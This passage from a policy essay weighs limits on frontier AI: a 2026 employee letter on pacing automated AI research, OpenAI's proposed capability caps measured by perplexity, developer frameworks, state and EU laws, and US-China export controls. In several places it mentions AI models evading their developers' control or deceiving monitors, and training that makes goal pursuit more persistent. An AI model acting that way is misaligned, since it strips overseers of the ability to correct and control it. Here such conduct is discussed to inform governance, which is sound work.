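### Limits that don't depend on weapons

On 28 July 2026, four days after the open letter on open weights, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

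The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not say when anyone should use them or how much of a slowdown would be enough. That probably made signing easier. There were 1,324 signatories by early August, according to Willison.

Some signatories work for companies that publish model weights. They include three people at Meta: Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research; and Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk. Under Meta's framework, the person in Yue's post carries out the company's risk assessments and can approve models for deployment. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Huxiu's *刚刚，来自Anthropic和OpenAI的1100名研究员联合起来向全人类发出了警告。* (2026) also reports that Mistral employees signed.

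Employees' signatures don't commit their companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement officially, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), and OpenAI said it wanted the open-source community to take part in the work. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for something quite different in an op-ed quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or would empower everyone.

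His August essay was clearer about pace, saying that any policy that delayed American releases, even by a month, could add significant risk to American leadership. He allowed that taking more time to reduce new risks might sometimes be worthwhile if American labs had a long lead. He also wanted labs to watch self-improving systems carefully and to "coordinate and adjust" at any sign of harmful behaviour. He therefore accepted in principle that labs might need to act together, but he set no limit in advance, and adjusting is much harder once a system's weights are public.

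In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to agree on a framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wanted the labs to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capabilities.

OpenAI then proposed limiting capability itself. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki had called for such limits and suggested perplexity as the shared measure. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

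Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the main reason for the proposed limits: even if a system is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They differ from a weapons limit because a model with no dangerous speciality could exceed them by being too much more intelligent than the people in charge of it.

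Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. In practice, models predict fragments of words, so a fair comparison has to allow for how each model divides the text. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum score.

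Measuring how well a model predicts varied text takes little compute and gives a single number, and better prediction tends to go with greater general ability. Anyone can calculate this number for an open-weight model, but outsiders can calculate it for a closed model only if the developer supplies the probabilities or gives an auditor access. A limit on it would therefore be easier to enforce on open developers. But people could train an open model past the limit after its release, so its developer would have to leave a margin.

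A limit on perplexity could also miss gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for completing tasks. A developer could keep a model's text prediction just inside the limit and still make the model much better at hacking or research.

The limit might encourage this kind of training, which could make a model pursue goals more persistently. Also, no perplexity score naturally corresponds to human ability, so somebody would have to decide which score was too far beyond it. Perplexity might still help as one of several measures, since a developer would find it harder to stay under the limit on all of them without really holding back.

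No major open developer appears to have formally accepted a shared limit on general capability. It is too early to conclude much from this, because OpenAI's proposal was only days old in early December and Chinese developers have not responded, which doesn't mean they have refused. The closest equivalents are measures individual developers have adopted for themselves. Meta has its own tests for loss of control, and Z.AI helped write a framework that includes loss of control among its red lines.

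### A first step or a substitute

An agreement on weapons could make a wider one easier. Developers would have to agree on tests, let outsiders check the results and delay a release that might earn them money, all of which a limit on autonomy would also require. A weapons agreement might also get rival governments to cooperate. Amodei thinks safety testing must be global to work, and that China might join a limited effort against AI-enabled biological weapons out of self-interest. A country that won't discuss slowing its AI research might still join such an effort.

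The methods developers use to meet a weapons limit won't necessarily help with autonomy. Filtering virology out of the training data doesn't stop a model from deceiving its monitors. When Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, it kept the general coding tasks. That is sensible for a commercial product, but it also preserves much of the skill that automated AI research requires.

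A weapons limit on publishing weights may also take effect too late. Deciding at release makes sense when the concern is an attacker, who needs access to the model, but a company could lose control of a model while still training it or using it internally. Meta partly recognises this by covering its own use of models and promising to give the authorities summaries of the risks where appropriate. A promise that covers only the publication of weights does not apply before release, and a closed developer could keep it without changing anything it does.

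The agreement would become a substitute for work on autonomy risks if developers and governments treated passing a weapons-uplift test as proof that a model was safe in general. This is plausible because tests for weapons uplift are better established than tests for autonomy.

A weapons agreement could reduce the danger by including tests for autonomy from the start, even if no threshold yet depended on them. Developers could run tests like Meta's on every leading model, open or closed, and publish the results. They could also repeat the tests on popular modified versions of open models to see whether further training had made these harder to monitor or control. Tse and colleagues say they will reconsider loss of control if evidence shows that open release makes it worse, and tests like these could provide that evidence.

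## What holds a developer to its limit

Most developers write their own limits, decide whether a model has reached them, and can change the wording afterwards. In April 2026, Meta dropped its rule against releasing high-risk models, and it could drop its tests for loss of control in the same way as soon as next month.

A developer can state a limit without being tested against it or bound by it. Meta stated a limit in its February 2025 framework. That April it published the weights of its Llama 4 models, and Özcan and colleagues found no public assessment of them against the framework, though the framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. The models were disappointing and may well have been far below every threshold, but nobody outside Meta could check. A developer that publishes a bad test result can still release the model unless somebody else can block the release or penalize the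 developer.

### The Seoul commitments

Many of the published limits go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to publish its approach before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

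That is a much stronger promise than anything in the July 2026 open letter. But every company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments don't provide for inspections or penalties.

The signatories included several developers of open weights, among them Meta, Mistral and Z.AI (then called Zhipu). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. What the three signatories published afterwards varies a great deal:

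- **Meta** released its framework a week before the Paris summit. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commended the company for keeping its word but objected that a model had to have all the capabilities a threat scenario required before it counted as enabling one. A model that solved only the hardest step would fall short, even if that step was the one that stopped most attackers.
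- **Mistral** had published only a framework for moderating inputs by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, with no further testing of capabilities. Moderating inputs does little for a model that people run on their own machines.
- **Z.AI** put its name to a detailed framework for open weights in November 2026, twenty-one months after the deadline.

A signature in Seoul was therefore a poor guide to what a company would do next.

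### Why one defection matters so much

An agreement to withhold dangerous weights is more fragile than an agreement to cut pollution, because a single developer that publishes gives the capability to everyone. If ten factories agree to stop polluting a river and one cheats, the river is still much cleaner than before.

If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping the limit, independently of one another, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one breaks it. For the chance that all ten keep it to reach 95%, each developer would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

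The calculation leaves out several things, including that not every developer can build a dangerous model. If only three of the ten can, the probability that the limit holds is 0.95³, or about 86%. But the other seven are likely to catch up, and as they do, the probability falls back towards 60%.

Developers also don't decide independently, because they face the same laws, investors and public anger after an attack. If all ten always kept or broke the limit together, the probability that it held would be 95%. If no two of them ever broke it together, their separate 5% risks would add up and the probability would be only 50%. Shared incentives push the probability towards 95%, provided that each developer is 95% reliable, but a price war could make all of them less reliable at once.

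The chance that every developer keeps its promise also falls over time. If a developer has a 95% chance of keeping its promise for one year, the chance that all ten keep theirs for three years is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. This calculation covers only the developers that promised, and an eleventh company that never signed anything would still be free to publish.

An agreement may be worth making even if one developer later breaks it. If that developer is six months behind the leaders, the others' restraint has delayed publication by six months.

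### What American state laws require

In February 2025, the Center for AI Policy complained, correctly, that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its own safety promises. California has since imposed such a requirement.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large one also has annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

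SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists three routes to such an incident:

- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
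- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law includes loss of control, which a limit on weapons alone leaves out. Its description of cyberattacks is narrow and doesn't clearly cover a model that helps a human hacker.

The law also disregards information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, but only if the source isn't an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too.

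Publishing weights counts as deployment under SB 53, because the definition includes letting others copy or modify a model. But the law sets no level of danger at which weights must stay private. The developer picks its own thresholds and can weaken them later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This permits revisions like Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A developer that reaches the same capability with less computing power or revenue is exempt from most of the duties.

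New York came closer to a binding limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's, including in the risks it lists. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

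Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor might well find that a company had ignored its own thresholds. But if the company has released open weights, the audit may come months after the release, when it can at most deter the next one.

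All three states rely mainly on disclosure and outside scrutiny. This helps by making it riskier for a company to break its word, but a company can still choose to promise very little.

### The European code

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. A developer that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act. Meta refused, while Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral committed to the code.

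The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capability; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge these risks acceptable, by criteria they define themselves.

The Act spares open-source models some paperwork, but open-weight developers get no exemption if their models pose what it calls systemic risk. The code's drafters recognised that developers can hardly monitor weights after release, and encourage them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

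Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the closest any of the four sets of rules comes to a power to stop a release, but it works much better for closed models. A company can withdraw a hosted service from Europe within hours. To keep dangerous weights private, the Commission would have to act before they are published, and the Act doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission's approval.

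### Testing before release

The obvious remedy is to test models before anyone can download them, as Amodei proposed in July 2026. He has support from people who don't sell closed models. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that governments should handle the risk from Chinese models like the risk from any other model, through mandatory safety testing. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but adds that this doesn't mean their developers should be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

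"Mandatory testing" could mean at least three things. A law might require developers to run tests and publish the results, which is close to what California does now. It might require them to give a government laboratory access to the model some weeks before release. Or it might require them to wait for permission to release it, and only a power to refuse that permission would make a weapons limit binding.

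A compulsory testing period for Kimi K3 would have given defenders the British and American results earlier. Its developer would still have released the weights unless the law also defined what result was too dangerous.

In the United States, a licensing rule would face a constitutional problem. Ben Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. When American courts have allowed licences for speech at all, they have generally required quick decisions and prompt review by a judge. Under those rules, a regulator would have little time to devise tests after a dangerous model arrived, so it would need clear tests and a stated pass mark beforehand. Setting these in advance seems wise even if weights turn out not to be speech.

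National testing also has limited reach abroad. An American rule could keep an untested Chinese model off American cloud services, but it couldn't stop a company in Beijing from putting the weights online.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wanted in part to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves.

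The ministries would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. In a question-and-answer session published by 凤凰网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson for China's commerce ministry warned that non-state groups might obtain such tools and said the controls should help keep AI under human control.

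This sounds like a weapons limit with the force of law, but the treatment of open weights makes it much weaker:

| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection to a hosted model), app or website | Not a technology export |
| Installed on servers abroad | Covered, if the technology is restricted |
| Installed on a company's own cloud abroad | Covered, but eligible for an automatic licence |
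| Released as open source | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Already public | Outside the controls |

The spokesperson said automatic licences would in effect let companies export as soon as they filed the paperwork. A developer could therefore publish a model that was very good at finding flaws and do little more than tell the government.

It is less clear how the rules would apply to a general-purpose model that could also write malicious code. The ministry offers easier treatment for open-source AI technology in general, but the malicious-code entry is a prohibition, and the ministry doesn't explain in its answers which would prevail. If the prohibition prevailed and officials read it broadly, it could keep the strongest Chinese models closed. If they read it as covering only specialised tools, it would hardly affect models like GLM-5.3.

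The proposal cannot control that model, whose weights are already public. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. China proposed to control this sort of capability about seven weeks after a Chinese company released the model's weights. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the proposal could still change before it becomes final.

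Beijing may be considering stricter measures. AsiaOne carries a Reuters report that the authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks also covered models the companies had not yet released.

### What export controls can still do

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. The department was treating access to a hosted model as an export, which China's draft explicitly does not. According to Joe Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. A Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026),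 reports that the department had withdrawn the order by early July.

The episode shows how much power a government has over a closed model, since one letter was enough to take two of the world's strongest models offline. If the weights had been published, a letter would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using it.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The most plausible are things an attacker or a rival developer can't simply copy. Advanced chips are the best example, since training a frontier model takes a great many and running or retraining a very large one takes a fair number. Unreleased weights are another, because a government can still tell a company not to publish them. But chip controls are poorly targeted at misuse, since they slow the development of every model, dangerous or not, and do little about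 a small one that runs on a single machine.

Critics doubt that controls on open models would do more good than harm. An essay in Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would effectively end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse by people inside the country. Another Just Security essay argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push universities, start-ups and foreign governments towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on governments to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and to let defensive tools spread.

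These are good objections to controlling all open models, but they are weaker against a rule that covers only models above a biological threshold. Few universities need a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and keeping market share would be an odd reason to publish one. But if only one of the two countries applied this rule, attackers could still use a model from the other.

### Whether the United States and China could agree

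During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese account). They did not sign a formal agreement on AI (Steve Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026).

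Biology is the most promising subject for a shared limit. A pandemic started by a terrorist in either country would soon spread to the other, and neither government benefits if a small group learns to start one. A limit would also cost developers little revenue, because few customers choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous viruses. In October, China proposed banning exports of certain technology for handling pathogens, which is some evidence that Beijing already worries about such knowledge spreading.

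Cyber capability is harder to limit because both governments want hacking tools for their own use, and customers pay for the coding skill that comes with hacking ability. The governments could agree to bar companies from publishing the strongest models but keep such models for themselves. That would protect hospitals from criminals but wouldn't protect either country from the other, and Chinese companies might see it as an attempt to take away the open models that have won them users abroad.

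Cheating on an agreement about publication is public, which is an advantage over most arms control. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years, but nobody can secretly publish a model for the whole world to download. However, the other side would find out only when the model was released, when it would be too late to stop it. The two governments would therefore need to check models before release, and that takes more trust.

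They could do some of the checking through a hosted service, without handing over weights, as the British and American testers of Kimi K3 did. But hosted access doesn't show how dangerous a model would become after someone retrained it. The tests are also sensitive, because a list of biological questions reveals which steps a government thinks are hardest. Harmless stand-in tasks would be easier to share.

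If it worked, an agreement would replace many companies' promises with two governments' duties to enforce a limit at home. If each party were 95% reliable, the chance that both governments kept the limit would be about 90%, compared with about 60% for all ten of ten companies. This assumes each government can control its own developers, and the agreement would not cover Mistral or any other developer outside the two countries.

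The incident channel might be a place to start. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. If American testers had found in that time that it gave serious help with a biological weapon, they would have needed a contact in Beijing and someone there with the authority to delay the release.
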